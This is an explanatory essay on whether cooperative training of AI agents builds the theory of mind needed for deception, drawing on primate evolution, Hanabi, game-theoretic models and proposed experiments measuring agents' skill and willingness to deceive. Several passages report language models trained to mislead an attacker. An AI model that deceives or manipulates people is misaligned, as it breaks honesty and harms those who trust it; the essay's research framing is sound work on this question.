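# Does training agents to cooperate also build the social cognition needed for deception?

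## What the question means and what would answer it

Social cognition is the set of abilities with which an agent perceives, predicts and influences other agents. Both cooperation and deception depend on it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Suppose Ana sees that Ben holds a card the team needs and infers that he does not know this. She can use one of the team's few hints to tell him. If the rules changed so that Ana scored when Ben blundered, she could use the same inference to choose a hint that would make him throw the card away.

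How far this case generalises matters to anyone who trains artificial agents to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on machines that help people and other machines find joint gains, and warned that the skills needed to cooperate can be hard to separate from those needed to coerce and compete. Biologists and psychologists disagree about a version of the same problem. Some hold that manoeuvring in social groups drove the evolution of intelligence, while others trace human social cognition to collaboration, shared care of young or teaching.

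### Minds and false beliefs

An agent has a theory of mind if it attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to others and uses them to predict or explain what they do. Premack and Woodruff (1978), writing about chimpanzees, called this a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, but inferring them yields predictions. The order of a theory of mind is how deeply these attributions are nested. "Ben believes the card is red" is a first-order thought, and "Ben believes that I believe the card is red" is second-order. People can follow at least seven levels, according to work cited by Dafoe and colleagues.

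The standard test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983 (described in Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room. The object is then moved to a second place, and the experimenter asks the child where the person will look for it on returning. To answer correctly, the child has to name the first place, which requires keeping track of a belief the child knows is false. Second-order versions ask what one character thinks another character believes.

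Wimmer and Perner also linked the understanding of false beliefs to deception. An agent that tries to plant a false belief must already understand that others can hold one. For the same reason, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists theory of mind among the capabilities a model needs to deceive, and notes that it also supports coordination.

Deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief, to the deceiver's advantage. It does not require a lie, or even speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the examples of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and greeting a celebrity by first name so that bystanders assume a friendship. Many philosophers add that the deceiver must act intentionally. Intention is hard to establish in a chimpanzee or a neural network, so researchers often define deception by behaviour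 instead. Biologists speak of tactical deception when an animal uses a normal behaviour in a context where another is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. For software, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes that an algorithm deceives when it causes a target to act as though a false proposition were true and does not itself operate as though it were true. Such definitions make deception testable, but a fixed routine that happens to mislead can satisfy them, so deceptive behaviour alone does not prove that the deceiver has a theory of mind.

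*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains a move called the finesse, which experienced Hanabi players use. One player gives a hint that leads a teammate to conclude wrongly that a certain card is ready to play. A third player, whose turn comes in between, sees the mistake coming and infers that the hint only makes sense if they hold the missing card that would make the play legal. They play that card, and the team plays two cards from one hint. The hinter has deliberately created a false belief, and the misled teammate benefits as much as the hinter does. Agents can therefore practise creating false beliefs in a game with no conflict of interest, but they cannot practise doing so against the believer's interests.

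Manipulation is broader than deception. It means steering another agent's choices by bypassing or exploiting its judgement, with or without causing false beliefs. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) includes guilt trips and persistent nagging among its examples, and the target of either usually knows what is happening.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

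Capability is what an agent can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary conditions. An accountant may know how to falsify the books, for example, and never do it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the two differently in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the usual model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the transition between failure and success, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. More ability always makes success more likely. For propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of a tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their example is a choice between a certain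 $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but neither a reckless agent nor a very cautious one will choose it.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also complain that many existing tests mix up the two quantities when the test situations vary in difficulty. This confusion is more likely with deception than with most behaviour, because an agent that rarely misleads anyone may be disinclined to, or may be trying and failing.

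### Games and training

Games differ in how far the players' interests coincide. Two people carrying a table downstairs are in a common-payoff game, where what is good for one is good for the other. Chess is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most real situations are mixed-motive. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers who all want their team to win but also earn a bonus for each goal they score.

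"Cooperative training" can mean practice in a common-payoff game or in a mixed-motive one, and the difference matters a good deal for the link with deception. The footballer chasing a bonus can gain by misleading a teammate about who is better placed to shoot, so an agent that deceives well after mixed-motive training may simply have learned to deceive there. Common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, remove that explanation. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a test of language models, uses the card game Hanabi for a related reason. It contrasts Hanabi with poker and Werewolf, where players reason about each other but also deceive each other.

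In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Self-play is training in which copies of the same model fill all the roles in a game, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself. Transfer is improvement on an untrained task caused by training on another, as when learning the violin makes the viola easier to learn. Any skill at deception that agents gained from cooperative training would be an example of transfer.

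### Three questions in one

Cooperative training need not build any model of other minds. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that meet head-on and must each swerve. Self-play will teach a pair to swerve to the same side, but which side depends on chance during training, so robots from separate runs will crash half the time. Neither robot represents what the other believes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe the general pattern in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), in which agents settle on specialised conventions that do not carry over to new partners. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents learned to signal to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, but with an unfamiliar partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

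A third possibility, between a private code and a theory of mind, is that an agent learns general rules about behaviour. *Chimpanzee minds* describes a "behavioural abstraction" hypothesis, under which a chimpanzee could group pursed lips and bristling hair as threat displays, expect a charge to follow, and get out of the way, without thinking about what the other animal feels or wants. It is hard to distinguish such rules from a theory of mind in tests without language. A subject that seems to understand what a rival can see may only be following a rule such as "she will approach the item if her eyes are open and her body faces it", to adapt an example from *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*. Dafoe and colleagues deliberately count such implicit adjustment as "understanding", and cite sports teams that learn through long practice to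 move like a single organism. That usage suits research on cooperation, where the result is what counts, but it is too broad for predicting deception. A private code is useless against a stranger and a rule about eyes fails once the rival stands behind one-way glass, whereas a model of beliefs should still work in both cases.

Performance with strangers is therefore better evidence than a high score among familiar partners, though it is not conclusive. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents agents that coordinate with independently trained partners by tracking the partner's attention and converging on a shared choice. These agents respond to the particular partner they are paired with, but tracking attention is less than attributing a belief to that partner, and even further from attributing a false belief.

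**Do agents reuse such models to deceive when the incentives change?** Reuse may come easily to Ana because she is an adult who has played many kinds of game. An agent might represent its partner's ignorance only as a cue to help, and be unable to use that representation for anything else. Theory does offer one example in which knowing more about what a partner knows, which can help agents cooperate, instead undermines cooperation. Two players play a fixed number of rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if the players know the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on to a depth at least equal to that number, then reasoning backwards from the last round leads both to defect in the first. With shallower knowledge of each other's knowledge, cooperation can survive. However, the argument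 assumes perfectly rational players, and defecting is not the same as deceiving.

**Does cooperative training change how willing an agent is to deceive?** Even the direction of the effect is unknown. An agent that has been rewarded for thousands of accurate signals may keep informing people out of habit. Or it may have learned that signals are a means to reward, in which case it will be truthful only while truthful signals are rewarded. Answering the questions about mind-modelling and reuse would not settle this one, because an agent can be skilled at deception but not inclined to use the skill, or eager to deceive but unconvincing. These two cases call for different precautions.

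### An experiment that would answer all three

The ideal study would randomly assign identical agents to four groups. The first would play common-payoff games with hidden information, changing partners often so that agents could not succeed by relying on a private code. The second would do a task that involves no other minds, such as inferring the order of a shuffled deck from unreliable instruments, with the same amount of practice and the same load on memory and planning. The third would train on zero-sum games, and the fourth would receive no training. Each group would need many separately trained agents because training runs differ. Bard and colleagues found Hanabi agents that had similar scores but used colour hints for different purposes, one to mark a card as safe to discard and another to show which card to play.

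Random assignment controls for selection. A species or commercial model that is good at both cooperation and deception may owe both to greater general intelligence, and only random assignment can separate that explanation from an effect of cooperative training. The solitary task controls for general improvement, because practice at any hard problem with hidden information may improve memory and inference, which also help with deception. The result would point to practice with other minds only if the cooperative group deceived better than the solitary group.

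The zero-sum group tests whether cooperation in particular improves deceptive skill. If the cooperative and zero-sum groups improve equally, any kind of practice with other agents is enough. The zero-sum group also gives a comparison for the size of the effect, because a rise in deceptive skill after cooperative training means little if competitive training produces a rise ten times as large. The untrained group shows how well agents could deceive from the start. This control matters most for language models, whose training data already contains a great deal of human deceit. It would also reveal whether the solitary task had itself made agents better or worse at deceiving.

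After training, every agent would take two tests against unfamiliar opponents that can be deceived. If an opponent ignored all signals or had no beliefs, no agent could deceive it, so every agent would look harmless.

The test of skill gives the agent a reason to mislead and measures how well it does. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) offers a good template. One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward. A second agent watches its movements, gaze and expression, questions it at intervals, and after ten rounds gets whichever box it is standing nearer to. In the cooperative version, both agents want the second to find the reward; in the competitive version, the first gains when the second goes wrong. A competitor that does not consider the other's beliefs will walk towards the reward and give it away. If it keeps still, its opponent has to guess and is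 right about half the time. The sign of deception is therefore an opponent that does reliably worse than chance. The cooperative version serves as a check, because an agent that cannot lead a partner to the right box may fail to mislead a rival through inability rather than restraint. This check is needed because most of the small vision-language models tested could not produce coherent signals, and telling them to reason about the other's beliefs made no reliable difference.

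Agents that can't understand instructions need a variant of this test. The experimenter would change the reward so that agents earn more by misleading their opponent, then measure how much practice each group needs before it does so successfully. Faster learning in the cooperative group would count as transfer.

In the test of willingness, the experimenter would not tell agents to deceive or to be honest. Deception would bring some gain, but honesty would remain a workable choice. The experimenter would record how often each agent misled its opponent, and would compare agents with equal measured skill at deception so that unskilled agents were not mistaken for honest ones. Cooperative training might raise scores on the first test and lower them on this one, and a single combined measure of "deceptiveness" would hide that result.

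*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) already covers part of this design. A language model had to protect private facts, such as which team an employee works in, from an attacker who already knew some of them. The model succeeded if the attacker left confident and wrong. Before training, it did so in 13% of the cases where the attacker had prior knowledge. Training that rewarded only correct estimates of what the attacker knew raised this to 41%, and training that rewarded only successful fooling raised the accuracy of those estimates from 13% to 35%. This is strong evidence that training either skill improves the other within one task. But both kinds of training used conversations where the model's job was to mislead, so neither was cooperative training. The researchers also assigned the goal of fooling the attacker, so the results don't show whether training affects a model's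 willingness to deceive.

Other partial evidence comes from evolutionary models, experiments with animals and children, and agents that learn games from scratch by reinforcement learning. The rest comes from language models. Some were trained on cooperative and social games, and researchers observed others deceiving without such training.

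## Two accounts of how social cognition evolved

Before the 1980s, most biologists believed that intelligence evolved to solve physical problems, such as finding food, remembering safe places and noticing signs of danger. The human version of this idea was called "Man the tool maker", and its supporters regarded complex societies as a by-product of technical skill. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Byrne describes how a few researchers came to suspect the reverse, a hypothesis that he and another psychologist named.

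### The Machiavellian account

Alison Jolly studied lemurs, which lived in complex social groups but seemed inept with objects. This would be odd if intelligence had to evolve before complex societies, so in 1966 she proposed that complex social life might have produced intelligence instead. Ten years later, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view. Captive monkeys were impressively good at working experimenters' gadgets, but he could see nothing nearly as difficult in their natural surroundings. He argued that the hard problems in a monkey's life came from dealing with other monkeys. The groups had formed for separate reasons, such as safety from predators.

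In 1982 Frans de Waal used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose allies. Byrne and Andrew Whiten drew on this comparison for the title of their 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which reprinted the older papers alongside newer studies.

Moll and Tomasello, in *Cooperation and human cognition*, describe the idea common to Humphrey, de Waal, and Byrne and Whiten as an arms race. A monkey that leaves its group is easy prey, so it has to stay and share food and mates with rivals. How much it gets depends on what the others do. A monkey that predicts them slightly better therefore gets a little more food and raises more young, and if the skill is heritable, the next generation will contain more good predictors. Those animals are harder to outwit than their parents were, so a monkey must predict better still to regain the advantage. Physical problems don't escalate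 in this way, since rain does not become harder to forecast when monkeys get better at forecasting it. The race slows only when the constant energy demand of a bigger brain outweighs the benefit of the extra cunning.

Deception is part of this race. Byrne and Whiten reported a case in which a young monkey saw an adult monopolising a good source of food and screamed. His mother, who outranked the adult, rushed over and drove it away, leaving the food to the youngster. This trick works only while mothers respond to screams. A mother who looked before charging would waste less effort, and her offspring would then do better to scream only when she could not see what was happening.

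Thirty years later, Byrne complains that some readers took the name "Machiavellian" too literally. Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, cooperative, kind and generous until they would benefit from doing otherwise, and the hypothesis covers friendliness as well as betrayal. For example, monkeys groom unrelated companions who later support them in fights. After a monkey quarrels with an important friend, one of them soon approaches the other peacefully, which usually repairs the relationship. Such behaviour is Machiavellian because it ultimately benefits the animal or its kin, whether or not it also helps others. Byrne distinguishes this from the personality trait Machiavellianism, a talent for setting aside conventional morality to use people.

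In *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On*, Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018) call it a common misconception that the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis concerns only competition. They trace the misconception partly to Byrne and Whiten's early work on baboons, which described deception as "a particularly sensitive yardstick" of Machiavellian intelligence. The hypothesis also covers manipulation without deception, such as coercion. At an orphanage in Zambia, a 24-year-old chimpanzee named Bobby forced two youngsters to press the buttons that released juice from a fountain three metres away, while he drank it.

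The account explains theory of mind less well. Byrne argues that an animal can manage most of this social life if it recognises individuals, remembers their ranks and friendships, and remembers who has helped whom. He thinks most recorded deceptions began as coincidences. For example, a youngster screams in earnest near food, ends up with the food, and tries screaming again. This takes good social knowledge and quick learning, but the youngster doesn't have to think about what its mother believes.

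Group size also doesn't predict which species can reason about minds. Great apes seem able to, yet many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape, and crows and parrots, which also show signs of it, mostly live in pairs. Some researchers reply that the real challenge is living in groups that keep splitting and merging, as chimpanzee groups do. Byrne points out that spider monkeys live this way and have shown no sign of reasoning about minds, whereas gorillas usually stay in cohesive groups and seem to do as well as other apes. He suspects that apes owe part of their social understanding to technical skill, because an animal that can break down a companion's actions to copy them can also use that analysis to predict what the companion will do. If he is right, the arms race explains much of primates' social skill, including some of their deception, but not the ability to represent beliefs.

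### Accounts that start from cooperation

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that interactions with other people shape children's cognitive skills and sometimes create them. Moll and Tomasello build on this in their "Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis", which proposes that competition drove the evolution of primate cognition in general, while cooperation drove the evolution of cognitive skills unique to humans, such as those behind complex technology, institutions and language.

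Their argument depends on a narrow definition of cooperation, in which partners are committed to a joint goal, take complementary roles, and are willing to help each other with those roles. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys in groups may seem to meet this definition, and some field researchers describe them as drivers, blockers and ambushers. In Moll and Tomasello's simpler description, each chimpanzee takes whatever position is still free and chases the prey from there, so the group surrounds the monkey without any animal having a plan for the group.

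A joint goal makes joint attention possible, meaning that two people can attend to the same thing and both know that they do. Moll and Tomasello illustrate how a shared activity gives pointing its meaning. If a stranger in a hardware shop catches a shopper's eye and points at a bucket, the shopper has no idea what the stranger means. But the meaning is obvious if a friend points at the same bucket while the two are looking for something to clean with.

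On this view, perspective-taking develops from joint attention. An infant who follows someone's gaze to another spot learns only that the other person is looking at something else. To grasp a difference in perspective, the infant has to realise that they are both attending to the same thing but experiencing it differently. Moll and colleagues found some support for this in infants of 14 and 18 months. The infants could tell which of three objects was new to an adult if they had explored the other two with her, but not if they had watched her explore them alone.

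Children come to understand false beliefs later, after several years of conversation in which misunderstandings and requests for clarification repeatedly show them that other people know different things. Deliberate deception requires this understanding, so Moll and Tomasello's argument implies that human deceivers rely on an ability that cooperation built. They also insist that the child has to take part, so a child raised alone on a desert island would have the right biology but would never develop this kind of perspective-taking. Their claim is about learning as well as evolution, which makes it more directly relevant to training than the arms-race argument.

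*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that Moll and Tomasello misunderstand primate societies, since monkeys and apes live in groups precisely to cooperate against dangers such as predators. This objection is only half right, because animals can protect one another by staying close together without having a joint goal in the narrow sense. The paper also accuses Moll and Tomasello of special pleading because they invoke a separate kind of intelligence for a single species.

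The cooperative-breeding hypothesis is less open to that charge because it starts from a pattern found in several species. In cooperative breeding, individuals other than the parents help care for and feed the young. *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, by Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, uses marmosets and tamarins as its main examples. All members of a group carry the infants, and helpers often offer them good food without waiting for them to beg. For at least six months, by contrast, a chimpanzee mother resists every attempt to take her infant. Marmosets and tamarins outperform their closest independently breeding relatives on social tasks, such as learning from others, but not on tasks such as tool use. Burkart and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since a monkey that tolerates its neighbours at close range and pays attention to them will learn more from them even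 if it is no cleverer.

They then ask what would happen if a clever ape took up shared childcare. The ape would already have some grasp of what others see and intend, but would use it mainly to compete. Shared care would add an impulse to help, and the ape could then use the same understanding to teach, to inform and eventually to pursue joint goals. Chimpanzees have the understanding but lack this impulse. Marmosets have the impulse, but no one has shown that they have the understanding. The two came together only in human ancestors. In this account, cooperation changed the propensity of an animal that already had much of the capability.

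Infants may also have played an active part. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, discuss a version of the hypothesis in which the decisive pressure fell on infants trying to win care and attention from adults. They try to reconcile it with an earlier proposal, from *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012), that early humans came to depend on foraging together and so had a direct interest in their partners' well-being. The infants' case makes the two accounts harder to separate. A baby with several possible carers gains by working out who is willing to help and how to keep their attention, so it has its own interests to pursue even in a very cooperative setting.

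Whiten, who had co-edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*, later made cooperation central to his own account. In *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, Whiten and Erdal (2012) ask how a medium-sized ape without claws or great speed could compete with lions for large prey. They argue that a band of hunter-gatherers works as a single predator, and that five things that strengthen one another make this possible: cooperation, egalitarianism, theory of mind, language and culture. In a survey of 24 foraging societies, Erdal and Whiten found that people in all but one shared food across the whole band.

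The link between theory of mind and cooperation is particularly relevant to deception. Theory of mind helps people coordinate, and cooperation in turn gives them good reason to let others read their minds, whereas being easy to read is a liability among rivals. A learner in a cooperative group may therefore get plenty of practice at reading minds, because the people around it are trying to be understood.

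Whiten and Erdal also accept the arms race, but suggest that the Machiavellian skill it produced could have helped to create an egalitarian society. Individuals seeking high rank became better at holding coalitions together, and everyone else became better at forming coalitions to restrain them. In small, stable bands with much to gain from sharing, this contest could have continued until trying to dominate others was no longer worthwhile.

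### Policing partners and working with them

The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts much of the social account. In *Social Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Niche Construction*, he agrees that changes in the physical environment cannot by themselves explain the growth of human intelligence and cooperation, since the same changes affected many other lineages. But he disagrees about which social problems mattered. In *Constructing the Cooperative Niche* (2014), he observes that much of the literature on social intelligence concerns the mental demands of policing cooperation, and argues that coordination can be very demanding too.

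Sterelny contrasts a mob with a team. A noisy mob can drive a lone carnivore off its kill if everybody turns up at the same place and time. Driving prey into an ambush takes planning and a division of roles, and each hunter has to see how the roles fit together. It also takes self-control. If one member of a team hunting a stag runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes through the gap. Sterelny points out that this hunter has not cheated anyone, because he would have been better off with his share of the stag. Vigilance against cheats would therefore not have saved the hunt.

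The Machiavellian hypothesis always included cooperation, as Byrne, and Hopper and colleagues, can point out. But most of their examples involve choosing and keeping partners through grooming, reconciliation and alliances, whereas Sterelny is concerned with carrying out a task alongside those partners. Whiten and Erdal come closer to conceding Sterelny's point. They contrast their emphasis on cooperation with the late-twentieth-century preoccupation with cheats and tactical deception, which Whiten's own earlier work had encouraged.

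Sterelny still thinks that cheating mattered. In the National Humanities Center's *The Evolved Apprentice* (2010), he describes an arms race that cooperation sets off. Joint work often succeeds even if some participants contribute less than their share, which tempts people to take the benefits without doing the work. Cooperators then have to watch for cheats, which favours intelligence, but intelligence also makes cheats more capable. Simulations in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* show a similar effect, since the memory that lets players recognise each other's strategies also makes false cooperation possible. The two accounts conflict much less in Sterelny's version, because successful cooperation gives people a reason to cheat.

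### Why an ability evolved and what it can be used for

Even a complete evolutionary history of social cognition would not show everything it can be used for now. Explaining why an ability evolved means identifying the effects that helped earlier generations survive and reproduce, but what the ability can do now depends on how it works. People read with their eyes, for example, although eyes did not evolve for reading. Inferring an ability's origin from its present use is equally risky. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* applies this point to Tomasello's work, arguing that because natural selection cannot look ahead, the benefits humans now get from cooperation do not explain why their ancestors first became more cooperative.

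In all the accounts above, abilities used for one purpose came to be used for another. In Burkart and colleagues' account, apes used their understanding of others mainly to compete, and humans later used it to teach. Moll and Tomasello trace perspective-taking to cooperation, but add that people use their social-cognitive skills to compete every day. Sterelny suggests that early humans learned to tolerate one another and act together while finding food and fending off predators, and then used the same capacities against bullies in their own group.

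Whiten's criterion for telling a theory of mind from a set of behavioural rules helps to explain why such changes can be easy. A mind-reader treats many cues as signs of one mental state, then uses that inferred state to guide different actions in different situations. Suppose an animal can learn from any of four cues that a companion has not noticed some food: the companion is asleep, facing away, behind a rock or newly arrived. The animal can respond by calling the companion over, eating quietly or waiting. If it learns a separate rule for each pairing of cue and response, it needs twelve rules. If every cue leads to the conclusion "she has not seen it", and that conclusion leads to each response, it needs only seven links.

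If a fourth response is added, leading the companion away from the food, the rule-follower has to learn it separately for each of the four cues, while the mind-reader learns it once and can apply it to all four. Whiten and Erdal note that another individual's failure to see something is an opportunity either to deceive them or to inform them. The representation itself does not determine which.

How an ability evolved can still affect how readily an animal uses it. In experiments that Moll and Tomasello review, chimpanzees use their knowledge of what others can see much better when competing than when cooperating. An agent that had only cooperated might have the opposite limitation, and represent a partner's ignorance without seeing it as something to exploit.

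### What each account predicts about training

Neither account is about artificial agents, so any prediction about training is an extrapolation. Training changes an individual agent rather than a population over many generations, and reward takes the place of survival. Still, each account describes conditions that should produce social skill, and a trainer can create or omit those conditions.

If the Machiavellian account is right, social cognition develops mainly through dealing with other agents whose interests partly differ and who improve in response. Mixed-motive games with partners that are also learning should then build a good deal of social skill. Common-payoff games should build much less, since no player gains by outwitting another. Skill at deception should rise along with skill at cooperation, because both draw on the same knowledge of other agents. An agent's willingness to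 cooperate should depend on its incentives and last only as long as cooperation benefits it. Byrne's point about coincidences also suggests that an agent that remembers its partners well might learn to deceive them without representing their beliefs at all, in which case a false-belief test would not reveal the danger.

Hopper and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the first, social complexity selects for better social cognition in particular, and in the second, it selects for greater general intelligence. If the first is correct, training agents with partners should help them only in dealing with other agents, whereas if the second is correct, it should also help them with tasks that involve no other agents.

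Under Moll and Tomasello's hypothesis, common-payoff training would play a much larger role. Players would need joint goals, practice in each other's roles, and communication that sometimes fails and has to be repaired. Such training should lead to perspective-taking and eventually to an understanding of false beliefs. The agent would then have a central component of deceptive skill without ever facing an opponent. Zero-sum training should teach an agent about others' goals and perceptions, but less about their beliefs. A pair of agents that succeeds through a private code would not be a fair test of the prediction about common-payoff training.

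The cooperative-breeding hypothesis implies that cooperative training mainly affects how willing an agent is to help. An agent with no model of other minds might become more helpful and still lack one, as marmosets apparently do. An agent that already had such a model would become keener to inform others, with little change in its ability to deceive them. A language model is closer to the second case, because it learns from a great deal of human writing before it is trained to cooperate. However, a shared reward probably would not instil marmosets' motive for helping. Marmosets give food to others even when they lose something by it, but a player in a common-payoff game never has to give up anything for a partner, so an agent could score perfectly while caring only about the score.

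Both accounts would expect deceptive skill to grow in mixed-motive games where players can cheat. Byrne would expect this because the players' interests conflict, and Sterelny because cooperation creates profits worth stealing. Tomasello and colleagues also include selection against cheats in their account. Skilled deception by agents trained on such games would therefore favour neither side. Common-payoff games can separate the accounts, because agents trained only on them never experience a conflict of interest. If these agents learned to deceive strangers faster than agents trained on a solitary puzzle, that would support Moll and Tomasello's view that cooperation alone can build the necessary understanding, and it would be hard to explain as the product of an arms race.

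## Evolutionary models in which cooperation selects for deception

Whether an arms race between cooperators and cheats would start depends on quantities such as how much of a burden a bigger brain is and how often cheats go unnoticed. Verbal arguments leave these quantities vague, but evolutionary models give them values. In these models, deceivers gain most from cooperators who try to be selective about whom they help, so cooperation is linked to deception mainly when it is selective.

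### Networks that grew by playing each other

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson simulated populations of 50 small neural networks. Each network received its own payoff and its opponent's payoff from the previous round and produced the probability that it would cooperate in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes that did calculations and up to ten that gave it a memory by storing earlier results. A network with none of these nodes always made the same move. Mutations added or removed nodes and changed the connections. The researchers used the number of nodes as a measure of intelligence and reduced a network's fitness as that number rose, so larger networks could spread only if they earned higher payoffs.

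In each of 50,000 generations, every network played a repeated game against every other, and high scorers left more offspring. Some populations played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and others played the snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each driver would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. If players meet only once, selection should eliminate cooperation from the Prisoner's Dilemma but leave some in the snowdrift game, about 23% of moves in these simulations.

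Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above those levels. Memory helps little when everyone defects, because there is nobody to cooperate with. Once some players cooperate, a network that can use past rounds to identify them can cooperate with them and stop wasting effort on the rest. Many of the evolved networks behaved roughly like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, though they often waited for two or more defections before retaliating. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats its own last move if that move scored well.

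These networks then created selection pressure for still larger ones. In the snowdrift game, selection for size increased with the share of tit-for-tat-like networks (a rank correlation of 0.20) and of Pavlov-like networks (0.24). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32, but only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was rarer, the pressure came from conditional strategies that defected most of the time. The best reply changed from one generation to the next as the mix of opponents changed. One such reply was the false cooperator, which cooperates at first and then defects. Some false cooperators cooperated once more after a long run of defections.

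Greater intelligence did not reliably make the populations more cooperative. Larger networks were associated with somewhat less cooperation on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma and very slightly more in the snowdrift game, with larger swings in cooperation in both. Conditional cooperators raised cooperation until it was safe to cooperate with everyone. Unconditional cooperators then multiplied, and defectors and false cooperators invaded and exploited them.

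McNally, Brown and Jackson add that close kinship might limit the evolution of intelligence. Among close relatives, selection can make everyone cooperate unconditionally, and an unconditional cooperator doesn't need a memory. This resembles the Machiavellian prediction that common-payoff training builds little social skill. However, their game has only two moves, so it leaves out the coordination problems that Sterelny thinks made cooperation mentally demanding.

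The false cooperators are deceptive only in the behavioural sense. Their networks received nothing but payoffs and need not have represented what an opponent expected. They also evolved in games that rewarded cheating from the first generation, so their evolution does not show that practising honest cooperation prepares an agent to deceive.

### When it pays to hide a defection

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, replaced the networks with three fixed strategies in a very large population that plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. A conditional cooperator tries to cooperate only with other cooperators. An honest defector never cooperates and doesn't hide it. A tactical deceiver also never cooperates but hides it, perhaps by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying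 about its record. Hiding lowers the deceiver's payoff by d.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes. They cooperate with honest defectors in a proportion s of interactions, and they fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q. A deceiver therefore receives cooperation if its disguise works, or if the disguise fails but the cooperator slips up anyway. The total probability is q + (1 − q)s, which equals q + s − qs. If x_CC, x_TD and x_HD are the shares of conditional cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors, their average payoffs per round are:

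- Conditional cooperator: π_CC = (b − c)x_CC − c(q + s − qs)x_TD − cs·x_HD
- Tactical deceiver: π_TD = b(q + s − qs)x_CC − d
- Honest defector: π_HD = bs·x_CC

A conditional cooperator gains b − c when it meets another conditional cooperator and loses c when it mistakenly helps a defector. Both types of defector gain only from cooperators.

Suppose that everyone is a conditional cooperator and a single deceiver appears. The cooperators earn b − c. The deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d, so deceivers spread if

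b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

If b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, cooperators each earn 1 per round, while a lone honest defector would earn only 0.3 and could not spread. A deceiver whose disguise works 80% of the time receives help in 84% of rounds, which earns it an average of 1.26 per round, so it spreads if deceiving reduces its payoff by less than 0.26. If the disguise works only half the time, the deceiver receives help in 60% of rounds and earns 0.9, so it cannot spread even if deceiving doesn't reduce its payoff. A deceiver can spread only if its disguise works more than about 58% of the time.

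The deceiver's payoff minus the honest defector's is bq(1 − s)x_CC − d, which is the net benefit of hiding. It is negative if there are no cooperators to fool, and also if s = 1, because cooperators who help everyone will help an open cheat too. The benefit grows as cooperators become more common and better at refusing open cheats.

If q stays constant, however, deceivers cannot last. Once they have replaced the cooperators, each loses d by deceiving and gains nothing. Honest defectors also gain nothing but lose nothing, so they take over, leaving neither deception nor cooperation. Deception and cooperation can coexist only if deception works less well as it becomes more common, for instance because cooperators who meet many deceivers learn to spot them. McNally and Jackson use the simplest version of this idea, q = 1 − x_TD, under which deceivers nearly always succeed when they are very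 rare and nearly always fail when they are very common.

With this rule and d = 0.2, the population settles into a stable mixture of roughly 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. These shares come from setting π_CC equal to π_TD with no honest defectors, which gives 8x² − 4x − 1 = 0, where x is the share of cooperators. Everyone then earns about 0.56 per round, compared with 1 before the deceivers arrived. The mixture is sensitive to the cost of deceiving, d, and the same calculation gives 50% deceivers at d = 0.1 but only about 9% at d = 0.4.

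Cooperators can also return after becoming very rare, if deception lowers a deceiver's payoff enough. A few cooperators among deceivers detect almost every deception but still help by mistake in a proportion s of interactions, so each earns −cs. The deceivers earn −d. The cooperators therefore increase if −cs > −d, which means d > cs, or d > 0.1 in this example. The published paper reverses this inequality, apparently by mistake, since its own payoffs imply the version given here. Honest defectors cannot invade the mixture as long as b(1 − s)x_CC² > d, which the 68% mixture easily satisfies.

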